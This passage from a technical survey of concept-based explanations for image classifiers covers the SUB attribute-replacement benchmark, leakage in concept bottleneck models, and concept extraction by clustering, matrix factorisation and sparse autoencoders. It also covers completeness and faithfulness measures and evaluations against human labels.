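Blurring can remove evidence for a concept, but it also produces unnatural images. Bader and colleagues instead generated realistic pictures with one attribute replaced by another. Their benchmark, SUB, contains 38,400 pictures based on 33 CUB species. In the paper's opening example, a concept model shown a Blue Jay with a yellow crown returned exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary Blue Jay. This example does not contribute to the benchmark scores, because yellow crowns are not among the final 32 replacement attributes.

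An image generator prompted for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The generator removes noise from both in steps. In the early steps, the method averages the two noise estimates wherever they are similar, which guides the jay towards the new crown colour. The method reduces this guidance as the pictures take shape and finally discards the second picture.

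The researchers started with 1,485 combinations of species and attribute and generated 500 pictures for each. They used an AI model that answers questions about images to filter out pictures without the intended attribute, then kept the 50 most confident matches. Volunteers then checked samples. This left 768 combinations, with 50 pictures each.

Concept models could be tested on the 17 replacement attributes that are also among the usual 112 CUB concepts. The table shows how often a model marked the new attribute as present and the replaced one as absent, and how well its predictions matched the labels of ordinary CUB test photographs.

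| Model | New attribute present | Old attribute absent | CUB concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Standard, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Separate network per concept | 0.4% | 100% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Standard, independent, image-level labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

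The best concept model in this 2025 comparison detected the new attribute 45.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% for people. The tasks differed somewhat, because people picked one option from a group, such as all crown colours, while the models gave a yes-or-no answer for each concept.

All the concept models did worse than a coin toss on new attributes, but not necessarily in the same way. The right answer for a new attribute is always "present", so a model that tends to answer "absent" will score low even if it responds somewhat to the image. The model with a separate network per concept is an extreme case, since it almost never detected the new attribute and always rejected the old one.

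A model that answers "present" with probability $p$ whatever the picture shows gets $p$ on new attributes and $1 - p$ on old ones, so its two percentages add up to 100%. The sum is 92% for the standard model with independent training, 133% for the concept embedding model and 191% for people. The concept embedding model's answers therefore seem to contain some information about the change, although its score of 45.7% looks worse than chance. This comparison is rough, because a model may mark old attributes as present more or less readily than new ones.

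The results show that the models are poor at detecting familiar concepts in new combinations, but they don't establish that species lookup is the only cause. Bader and colleagues consider them strong evidence that the models infer concepts from the species. However, a model that always returned the original species' list of concepts would score close to 0% on both tests, because it would miss the new attribute and keep the old one, and the standard models score well above that. They may have retrieved the list of another species that resembled the altered bird, or responded unpredictably to generated images. Volunteers also found that some of the pictures no longer looked like the original species, though for 27 of the 33 species most of them did.

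Training on image-level labels did not improve the detection of new attributes. Models trained on annotators' certainty ratings detected even fewer of them, 6% to 13%, but correctly rejected the old attribute 92% to 94% of the time, so they too seem to have been inclined to answer "absent".

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and other vision-language models, which chose the best match from all the options in an attribute group, plus "none". With 15 colours, for example, a random choice among 16 answers would be right about 6% of the time. Chance averaged 9.3% over the benchmark, and the best vision-language model scored 46.8%, about five times that. The concept embedding model scored 45.7%, but this was below the 50% chance level of its yes-or-no test, so the two scores do not indicate similar ability.

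The vision-language models were also biased towards the species' usual appearance. In 18% to 27% of cases, they chose the attribute that had been replaced, two to three times as often as expected by chance.

Bader and colleagues found that, for the 17 attributes in both CUB and their own dataset, SUB, only 57.5% of CUB's image-level labels agreed with the shared label, while human checks supported 98.9% of SUB's labels. The 57.5% is consistent with the 82% agreement that Saralajew and colleagues found, because it covers far fewer attributes and apparently only species whose shared label is "present". Across all 112 concepts, Bader and colleagues also found about 82% agreement.

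### When leakage helps

If the concept list omits "black collar", a Blue Jay classifier can use the collar only if that information reaches the class predictor some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign if it supplies what the list lacks and stays separate from the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting a concept. In the earlier example with scores of 0.55 and 0.65, the leakage is not separate, because correcting the "blue crown" score erases the information encoded in its decimals.

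To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty during training. For each photograph $x_i$, the computer replaces the predicted concepts with the true labels $c_i$, leaves any other information in place, and penalises errors in the species $y_i$:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_Y\big(f(\tilde g(x_i, c_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\tilde g(x_i, c_i)$ is the output of $g$ after this replacement. The class predictor must therefore learn to use correct concepts together with any other inputs.

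Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% species accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without them. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the larger one also benefited from corrections. For an average species, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were the same as in the smaller model, compared with only 2.0 without the new penalty. This is good evidence that a model can use extra information without ignoring its named concepts.

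Espinosa Zarlenga does not claim that leakage is always harmless, and leaves aside the danger that a model learns misleading shortcuts, a risk for deep networks in general. The 22 concept scores also explain a prediction only partially, because they do not show what the other 500 units contributed to it.

This argument does not justify poor grounding either. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a network with the new penalty but no penalty for wrong concept scores. Its predictions still improved when they replaced selected units with true concept values, even though those units predicted the concepts less accurately than a normal bottleneck does. A model can learn to use corrections without learning to detect the concepts well in the image. If it computes its "striped wing" score from the bird's head, a birder who checks the wing is not checking the evidence the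 model used.

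## Extracting concepts without labels

In a concept bottleneck model, each concept unit is given a name, such as "striped wing", before training, when no one yet knows what the unit will respond to. Extraction methods instead find recurring patterns in the embeddings of a trained network, and people name the patterns afterwards. This avoids errors in concept labels, but the names can still mislead, and the patterns may account for only part of what the network computes.

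### Clustering pieces of photographs

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that groups image patches with similar embeddings. The researchers divided each of 50 photographs of one class three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which gave 7,250 patches in total. The coarse divisions tend to isolate objects, and the fine ones textures. Software enlarges each patch to the network's input size, pads it with grey, and records its embedding at one layer.

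The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into 25 clusters by repeatedly assigning each embedding to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest to each centre. It drops clusters that have few members or whose pieces come from only one or a few photographs. For Blue Jays, the remaining clusters might be crests, barred wings and branches.

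ACE scores each cluster's importance by using its pieces as the example pictures for TCAV, so the score does not measure the size of the effect. Every piece comes from a known place in a photograph, so ACE needs no extra step to locate a concept in the pixels.

People have to name the extracted clusters. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe clusters in one word, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which are different claims about what the network detects.

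ACE can reveal concepts that nobody would have thought to test. The most important concept for basketball photographs was the players' jerseys, which ranked above the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. They also pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, the network still assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, so the arrangement of the parts apparently mattered little for those classes.

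Some clusters are incoherent, and others look like duplicates. For example, ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similar importance. Each piece can belong to only one cluster, so a piece of crest cannot be an example of both "blue" and "pointed". Dropping rare clusters removes clutter, but it could also remove a cue that decides the prediction in the few photographs where it appears.

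### Splitting embeddings into non-negative parts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, let one piece of an image contain several concepts. They start from photographs that the network assigns to a class, including wrongly assigned ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. They cut out rectangular crops, which avoids ACE's grey filling, and record the embeddings in a table $A$ with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates $A$ by two smaller tables without negative numbers:

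$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - U W^{\mathsf T}\|^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Here is an invented example with three crops, three numbers per embedding and two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

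The first crop contains 2 units of the first concept, the second crop contains 1 unit of the second concept, and the third contains 1 unit of each. If the first crop shows a crest, the second a black collar and the third both, a person might name the concepts "crest" and "black collar". For a new photograph, the computer keeps $W$ fixed and looks for the non-negative amounts that best fit the photograph's embedding. An embedding of $(2, 6, 3)$ gives 1 unit of crest and 2 of collar.

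Late layers may merge several patterns into one concept that nobody can name. When this happens, Fel, Picard and colleagues take the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorise their embeddings again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into smaller ones.

*CRAFT* measures importance by changing the amounts at random, rebuilding the embedding and running the rest of the network. Let $Y$ be the resulting class score and $m_i$ the random factor applied to concept $i$. The total Sobol index is the average share of the variation in $Y$ that remains when the factors for all other concepts, $m_{-i}$, are fixed:

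$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid m_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

If $Y = 3m_1 + m_2$ and the two factors vary independently by the same amount, the indices are $9/10$ and $1/10$. Unlike TCAV, this index reflects the size of an effect, and it includes effects that appear only when concepts change together. But it has no sign, so a concept that lowers the Blue Jay score can rank as high as one that raises it.

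### A heat map for one concept

An attribution method can produce a heat map for a single concept if it explains how strongly the concept is present in the input instead of explaining the class score. Gradient methods need the derivative of that strength, which is difficult to obtain with matrix factorisation because the strength is found by searching for the best fit.

The solution in *CRAFT* is implicit differentiation, which gets the slope from a condition that the best fit must satisfy. With a single concept vector $w$ and a positive amount $u$, the condition and the slope are

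$$w \cdot (h - u\,w) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial h} = \frac{w}{w \cdot w}.$$

For the crest vector $(2, 0, 1)$, the slope is $(0.4, 0, 0.2)$. With several concepts, the computer solves all their conditions together. An ordinary backward pass then continues from the embedding to the pixels, or to the grid of a convolutional layer for Grad-CAM.

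In the paper's opening example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. Separate maps for the two most influential concepts marked the ground and the astronaut's trousers. The researchers named these concepts "dirt" and "ski pants" by interpreting the crops in which each was strongest, and suggested that the second came from photographs of people shovelling snow. The maps depend on the attribution method used to produce them.

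### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild embeddings from a few active units, called latents. The encoder turns an embedding $h$ into activations $z$, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z = \max(0,\, W h + b), \qquad \hat h = D z, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the sparsity term, penalises activations with weight $\lambda$. Some versions replace the sparsity term with a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest activations. Each column of the decoder matrix $D$ is the direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary.

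Suppose two patches have the embeddings $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. Latents with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ can rebuild both patches, but each patch needs two active latents, whose activations add up to 3. Latents with unit-length directions along $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ need only one activation of about 2.24 per patch. The sparsity term therefore favours the second dictionary.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats all three methods as ways to approximate a table of embeddings by amounts multiplied by concept vectors. Clustering allows one concept per piece, matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder limits how many concepts are active. In the paper's tests on four large vision models, autoencoders rebuilt embeddings more accurately than older methods at the same sparsity. Autoencoders also train in small batches, like other networks,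 so they can handle far more data.

An autoencoder's concepts are usually shared by all classes. Its dictionary can have thousands of latents for an embedding of 768 numbers, whereas CRAFT describes a class with a short list of concepts. A person names a latent by looking at the images that activate it most, or an AI model proposes a name. The latent's activation at each grid position gives a coarse map of where the concept appears in an image, and attribution methods can trace the activation back to pixels.

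The autoencoder does not measure how much each latent affects the class score. If the score for class $i$ is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, with weights $w_i$, then latent $j$, with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, adds $z_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j)$ to the score. In earlier layers, researchers have to estimate the effect by computing a gradient or by changing the latent and measuring the result. The reconstruction error $h - \hat h$ can also contribute to the score, and that part cannot be attributed to any latent.

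### How much of the model's performance the concepts recover

Ten concepts can each have a high TCAV score and still be too few to explain the predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore define completeness, the share of the model's performance that the concepts recover. They compute concept scores for each image, train a mapping from those scores back to the embedding, and let the rest of the original network classify the result. If $a_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy this achieves, $a_{\text{model}}$ the original accuracy and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, then

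$$\text{completeness} = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_r}{a_{\text{model}} - a_r}.$$

For a 200-species bird classifier with 80% accuracy, a set of concepts that allows 60% accuracy has a completeness of $(60 - 0.5)/(80 - 0.5)$, or about 0.75.

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts, and removing one concept can reduce it to zero. Suppose the output is positive if exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. The two concepts together determine the output, but either one alone predicts it no better than chance. Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the total completeness among the concepts, so each concept in this example gets one half. They call this method ConceptSHAP. They also look for concepts by training directly for completeness, with an added term that pulls each concept towards its nearest image patches and keeps the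 concepts different from one another.

Using random guessing as the baseline can make a useless concept look informative. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula for the case where the concept and the prediction are both yes or no. Its accuracy term is the accuracy of guessing the more common prediction for each value of the concept. Suppose a concept is present in half of the photographs, and the model answers "Blue Jay" for 90% of those and for 60% of the rest. The best guess is "Blue Jay" either way, and it is right 75% of the time. With a random baseline of 50%, the concept gets a completeness of 0.5 although it never changes the guess. With a baseline of always guessing "Blue Jay", its completeness would be 0.

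### Recomputing the class scores from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja consider the trained mapping in the completeness score a larger problem. They ask for a simple surrogate whose arithmetic a reader could follow, but the mapping is a two-layer neural network.

They also reject tests that delete a concept and measure how far the class score falls, because these have the same problems as deletion tests for pixels. The evidence that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV comes from such a test.

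Kumar and Ahuja replace the trained mapping with a fixed weighted sum. If $c_{ik}(h)$ is the score of concept $k$ in the explanation of class $i$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance, the reconstructed class score is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik}(h).$$

This linear surrogate has no adjustable parts, and it uses the importances, which earlier surrogates ignored. It has the same form as the final layer of an ordinary classifier. They report the average absolute error in the class scores and an error in the probabilities calculated from them:

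$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

The probability error ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. If the model gives Blue Jay 0.9 and Indigo Bunting 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3, even though both rank Blue Jay first.

To check the measure, they built an explanation from the model's own final weights, which should be perfect, and then damaged it by replacing the importances with random numbers, and then the concept vectors as well. The table gives the average probability error over ten runs for their surrogate and for two earlier ones, from ICE (another method based on matrix factorisation) and ConceptSHAP.

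| Surrogate | Model's own weights | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The ICE surrogate never uses the importances, so randomizing them does not change its result. The trained ConceptSHAP surrogate gives its best score to the completely random explanation. Its mapping has about a million parameters and can evidently recover the prediction from random directions. The perfect explanation scores poorly even though its concept scores are the class scores up to scale, so training the mapping may have failed.

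The linear surrogate gets the order right, but its zero in the first column is guaranteed because the perfect explanation has exactly the same form as the surrogate. Even with random importances, the surrogate picked the model's top class for 97.5% of images, so agreement on the top class is a very weak test of faithfulness.

### Seven methods on the same classifier

Kumar and Ahuja compared seven extraction methods on a classifier for Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals. Each method found five concepts per class.

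| Method | How it finds concepts | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | training for completeness | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | matrix factorisation | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | matrix factorisation | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | several directions per concept | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
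| HU-MCD | MCD with an image-segmentation model | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | sparse reconstruction | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

On the same classifier, the completely random explanation had errors of 3.17 on the class scores and 0.883 on the probabilities, so four of the seven methods did no better than random on the class scores. CRAFT also came close to random on the probabilities, despite choosing the model's top class for 90.6% of images. This can happen if the surrogate's probabilities are nearly equal across classes. If the model gives the right class 95%, and the surrogate gives it 2% and every other class about 1%, they agree on the top class but the error is still 0.93.

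The sparse autoencoder did best, but its error of 0.195 means that it misplaced about a fifth of the probability on average. MCD did better on CelebA, where the network predicts attributes of faces. It had a lower score error than the autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16) and agreed with more of the network's answers (96.6% against 81.9%). For a network that estimates age, the autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO, the only other method tested there, was off by 32.6 years.

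More concepts did not reliably help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four barely improved or got worse on at least one measure.

Kumar and Ahuja blame two features of the methods. Most learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the surrogate has to apply concepts learned from Blue Jay images, for example, to all other images too. Most also don't aim to reproduce the class scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the full score only by adding a remainder that people can't interpret.

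The comparison disadvantages methods that were not built for a linear readout. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variation, so they can't serve well as weights. In the earlier example, $Y = 3m_1 + m_2$ is 4 when both factors are 1, but using the indices 0.9 and 0.1 as weights gives 1. CRAFT's large error shows that a reader who multiplies the listed amounts by the listed importances would get the wrong scores, and few people would know what else to do with them. The error doesn't prove that the network doesn't use CRAFT's concepts, because CRAFT was designed to rebuild the embedding and pass it through the rest of the network.

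The benchmark also covers only the final layer. Kumar and Ahuja say that their measure does not apply to earlier layers, where the remaining computation is not a weighted sum. Researchers often use extraction to study those layers, and the ranking may not hold there. The benchmark also does not test whether people can understand the concepts or whether latents agree with human labels.

### Different concepts from each training run

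An autoencoder trained twice on the same embeddings can produce two different lists of concepts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured this by pairing the concepts of two runs one to one so that the paired directions agree as closely as possible. For $n$ concepts with directions of length 1, the stability is the average cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)}$$

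Here $\pi$ runs over all pairings. Four autoencoders were trained on embeddings from DINOv2, a large vision model. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed between runs, and the stability was about 0.5. In one comparison, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another.

As a first approximation, the researchers interpret the average of 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts stayed the same and half are new. The average would also be 0.5 if every concept had turned by 60 degrees, so it isn't enough to confirm their interpretation. In either case, a researcher who names a latent after one run may be unable to find it after the next.

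This happens partly because many dictionaries can achieve nearly the same loss on millions of embeddings, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Even with only the patches $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, two different dictionaries could rebuild both exactly, so their losses differed only in the sparsity term.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues reduce this freedom by requiring each concept vector to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the example, every concept must lie on the line segment between $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, which rules out $(1, 0)$. They report stability close to that of the older methods. A relaxed version that allows small departures from the averages reconstructs embeddings as well as ordinary autoencoders do.

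Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that the encoder is a weak point of sparse autoencoders, because it has to estimate all activations in a single step and its errors then affect how the dictionary is trained. They tested this on artificial embeddings with known concepts. In one setting with about 3,000 latents, a standard autoencoder found the true directions almost perfectly, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Recomputing the activations by optimisation, with the same dictionary, raised the correlation to 0.975. Recomputing helped little when the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions.

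Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. For each embedding, it searches for the activations with the lowest loss and then updates the dictionary. The sparsity term makes activations too small, so the method recalculates them without it, keeping the same latents active. For example, if a latent's activation should be 2 and the search minimises $\frac{1}{2}(2 - z)^2 + 0.5z$, the search gives 1.5 and the recalculation restores 2. Another penalty keeps latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

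On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of the six on each measure. ConSDL's advantage over the best autoencoders is therefore mostly in the activations. The six did not include the archetypal autoencoder.

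Stable concepts can still be wrong, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would be perfectly stable. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, although in their artificial data stability and recovery of the true concepts rose together. Duplicate latents can also raise the stability score. Without the penalty on similar latents, one version of ConSDL had a higher dictionary similarity on a vision model (0.85, against 0.78 with the penalty), but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates.

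The size of the dictionary also changes the concepts. A ConSDL latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six latents in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. No single size is obviously correct, so even with a perfectly repeatable method, the researcher must decide how finely to divide what the network has learned. ConSDL also takes more compute to train, and the experiments in its paper used only fairly small models.

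### Building the extracted concepts into the network

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses unfaithfulness by making the network use the extracted concepts. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes only the reconstructed embedding $\hat h$ to the rest of the network. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cannot influence the prediction, so every part of the class score can be attributed to a concept.

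The layers themselves also have a special form, called B-cos. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1, a B-cos unit returns

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,\big|\cos(\hat w, x)\big|^{B-1}.$$

The layer computes a weighted sum of its input numbers, with weights that depend on the input and no added constant. A chain of such layers is also a weighted sum, so the Blue Jay score splits exactly into contributions from each concept, and each concept's activation into contributions from pixels. The heat map for a concept comes from the network's own calculations, without enlarging a grid.

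As with Integrated Gradients, contributions that sum exactly to the output don't show how it would change if an input changed. With $B = 2$, $\hat w = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the cosine is 0.6, so the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, all of which is credited to the first input. If the second input were 0, the output would be 3, so the second input lowers the output by 1.2 even though its contribution is zero.

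Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by using them to rank concepts by importance, then deleting the concepts in that order. Class scores and accuracy fell faster than when the concepts were ranked by Sobol indices or gradients. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to deletion applies here too, but the large difference between the orderings is still evidence for the contributions. In one early layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions, which Parchami-Araghi's team traced to a small set of concepts that contributed to every decision.

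On ImageNet, adding the autoencoders to B-cos networks lowered accuracy by less than 3%. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts shared by all classes, which makes mistakes easier to explain. When a network classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts that the researchers described as balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes, while others contributed to only one. CRAFT has a separate list of concepts for each class, so it would not allow such a direct comparison.

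FaCT explains the altered network, so it can't explain an ordinary classifier's predictions. It also uses standard sparse autoencoders, which can learn different concepts when trained from different seeds. Two versions of the network could therefore explain the same Blue Jay image differently, even though each explanation would add up exactly to its own version's score.

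## Measuring extracted concepts against human labels

Extraction methods need no concept labels, but showing that a latent detects striped wings usually requires photographs that people have labelled for striped wings. Any faults in those labels then affect the evaluation. People could inspect the latents directly instead, but a dictionary can contain thousands of them.

Klotz and colleagues accept human labels as a stand-in for human judgement and define interpretability as agreement with those labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on whole-image embeddings that two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, produced for CUB photographs, and compared the latents with CUB's 312 attributes. They repeated this with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using its 80 object categories as the concepts.

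### Matching latents to attributes

The comparison ignores how strongly a latent is active and records only whether its activation is above zero. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's active photographs that have the label. Recall $R$ is the share of the labelled photographs in which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the first three of six photographs are labelled "striped belly", and a latent is active only in the first two. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 score is 0.80.

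The simplest method pairs each attribute with the latent that has the highest F1 for it. This works badly if the autoencoder has split a concept among several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also build small groups of latents. They choose a first latent, remove the photographs it covers from the target, and then look for the latent that best fits the rest. The group counts as active if any member is active.

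In the example, 110000 leaves 001000 as the remaining target. A latent with the pattern 001001 covers the missing photograph but adds a false alarm. Together they give 111001, with a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. The method stops when adding another latent would not raise F1 or, in the main experiments, when it reaches three latents.

Adding a latent can never remove a false alarm, so the first choice matters. F1 would rank a latent with the pattern 111100 (0.86) above 110000 (0.80), and the group could not improve from there. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing latents by $F_{0.5}$, which gives precision more weight. $F_{0.5}$ ranks 110000 (0.91) above 111100 (0.79), and if the dictionary also contains 001000, adding it makes the group match the labels perfectly.

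The "any member" rule doesn't suit every way of splitting a concept across latents. Klotz and colleagues motivate the groups with a hypothetical example in which one latent is for stripes and another is for the belly region. Under the rule, this group would include every photograph with a visible belly, striped or not. The rule works better if one latent responds to striped sparrows and another to striped woodpeckers.

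Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did for all four types of autoencoder tested. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per attribute, half the attributes needed five or fewer. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder hasn't properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

### Checks with untrained autoencoders

A large dictionary will contain good matches by chance. If each latent were active in each of the six photographs with probability one half, one in 64 would match 111000 exactly, so there would be about two perfect matches among 128 latents and about 64 among 4,096. Perfect matches disappear with thousands of photographs, but the best score still rises with the number of latents. Klotz and colleagues confirmed this with untrained autoencoders and subtracted the untrained score from the trained one.

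Untrained autoencoders and random activations also served as controls for testing several existing measures of quality. One of these, the monosemanticity score, measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. It barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Another measures how well the latents preserve which images are close together in the embedding space, and it was higher for the untrained autoencoder. Random projections often preserve distances well, so this measure is a poor guide to whether the latents correspond to concepts. The matching score, by contrast, fell clearly in both control conditions.

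### Changing one attribute of a bird

A latent can match the label "striped belly" by detecting a species that usually has one. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues created synCUB, a set of paired images in which only one attribute of the bird should differ. They gave an image generator a CUB photograph and a second picture showing the desired attribute, and told it to keep the bird's identity, pose and background unchanged. SUB, the earlier benchmark of birds with a replaced attribute, doesn't provide such pairs.

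The researchers generated 3,063 pairs and kept 2,933, covering 43 attributes. A classifier flagged 54% of the pairs for people to check. In a later blind check, people rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs and 10.7% of a sample of unflagged ones, so about a tenth of the unreviewed pairs may be faulty. A companion set, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs in which the generator removed one kind of object from a scene. People checked all of these pairs.

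The response score uses the groups of latents matched to the attributes beforehand. If the edit changes a solid belly to a striped one, the "striped" group should switch on and the "solid" group should switch off. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in the group for the added attribute, counting +1 for switching on, −1 for switching off and 0 for no change. Let $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ be the same average for the removed attribute. Then

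$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose that in ten pairs the "striped" group switches on four times and off once, while the "solid" group switches off three times and on once. The averages are 0.3 and −0.2, so the score is 0.5. A perfect score would be 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added.

The score was near zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations, and it separated them from trained autoencoders more clearly than any other measure. The score is strict, because a latent that becomes much more active without crossing zero counts as unchanged.

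An edit should not change the groups for other attributes, but an average of 21% of them switched on or off in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this drift low. Random switching in both directions would cancel out in the response score rather than inflate it, but someone reading the latents as an explanation would see a fair number of unintended changes.

### Better matches but weaker responses

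Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. The clearest case was an autoencoder that keeps the 32 largest activations, trained on CLIP embeddings of CUB. Its match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, even with the untrained score subtracted, but its response score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, three of the four types of autoencoder also responded worse at the largest sizes, although their matches with the labels stayed level or improved.

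One plausible explanation is that a large dictionary has room for latents that detect individual species or typical scenes. A few species latents together could reproduce the labels for "striped belly", but they would stay active when the generator removed the stripes. Similarly, a concept bottleneck model can predict concept labels accurately without detecting the concepts themselves.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. But the decline was milder with DINOv2, and one type of autoencoder that learns nested dictionaries responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. CUB also has only about 6,000 training photographs, which is few for learning 4,096 latents. For two types of autoencoder, the reconstruction error on CUB test photographs rose with dictionary size, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. The best size may be larger with more training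 data.

### Recovering categories without their labels

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained much larger dictionaries, with 16,384 latents, on 100 million ImageNet patches embedded by DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2. They then tested whether the latents had recovered the categories of ADE20K, a dataset in which people labelled the regions of each scene. They used these labels only for the evaluation.

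For each category, they found the latent that best predicted which patches belonged to that category and computed its average precision, which measures how highly the latent ranked those patches. They counted a category as recovered if the average precision was at least 0.3.

| Method | Mean average precision | Categories recovered |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
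| Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Nested autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents | 0.389 | 57.6% |

Sparse autoencoders were much better than the older methods at recovering the labelled categories. Having more candidates doesn't fully explain the advantage, because k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst. But even the best autoencoder missed about four in ten categories at a fairly lenient threshold. The comparison also included no supervised method, so it doesn't show how much of the missing information was in the embeddings.

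Accurate reconstruction did not guarantee recognisable concepts. The autoencoder reconstructed embeddings from another vision model, Perception Encoder, with lower error than those from DINOv3 (0.149 against 0.274 on ADE20K), but recovered only 9.2% of the categories from them.

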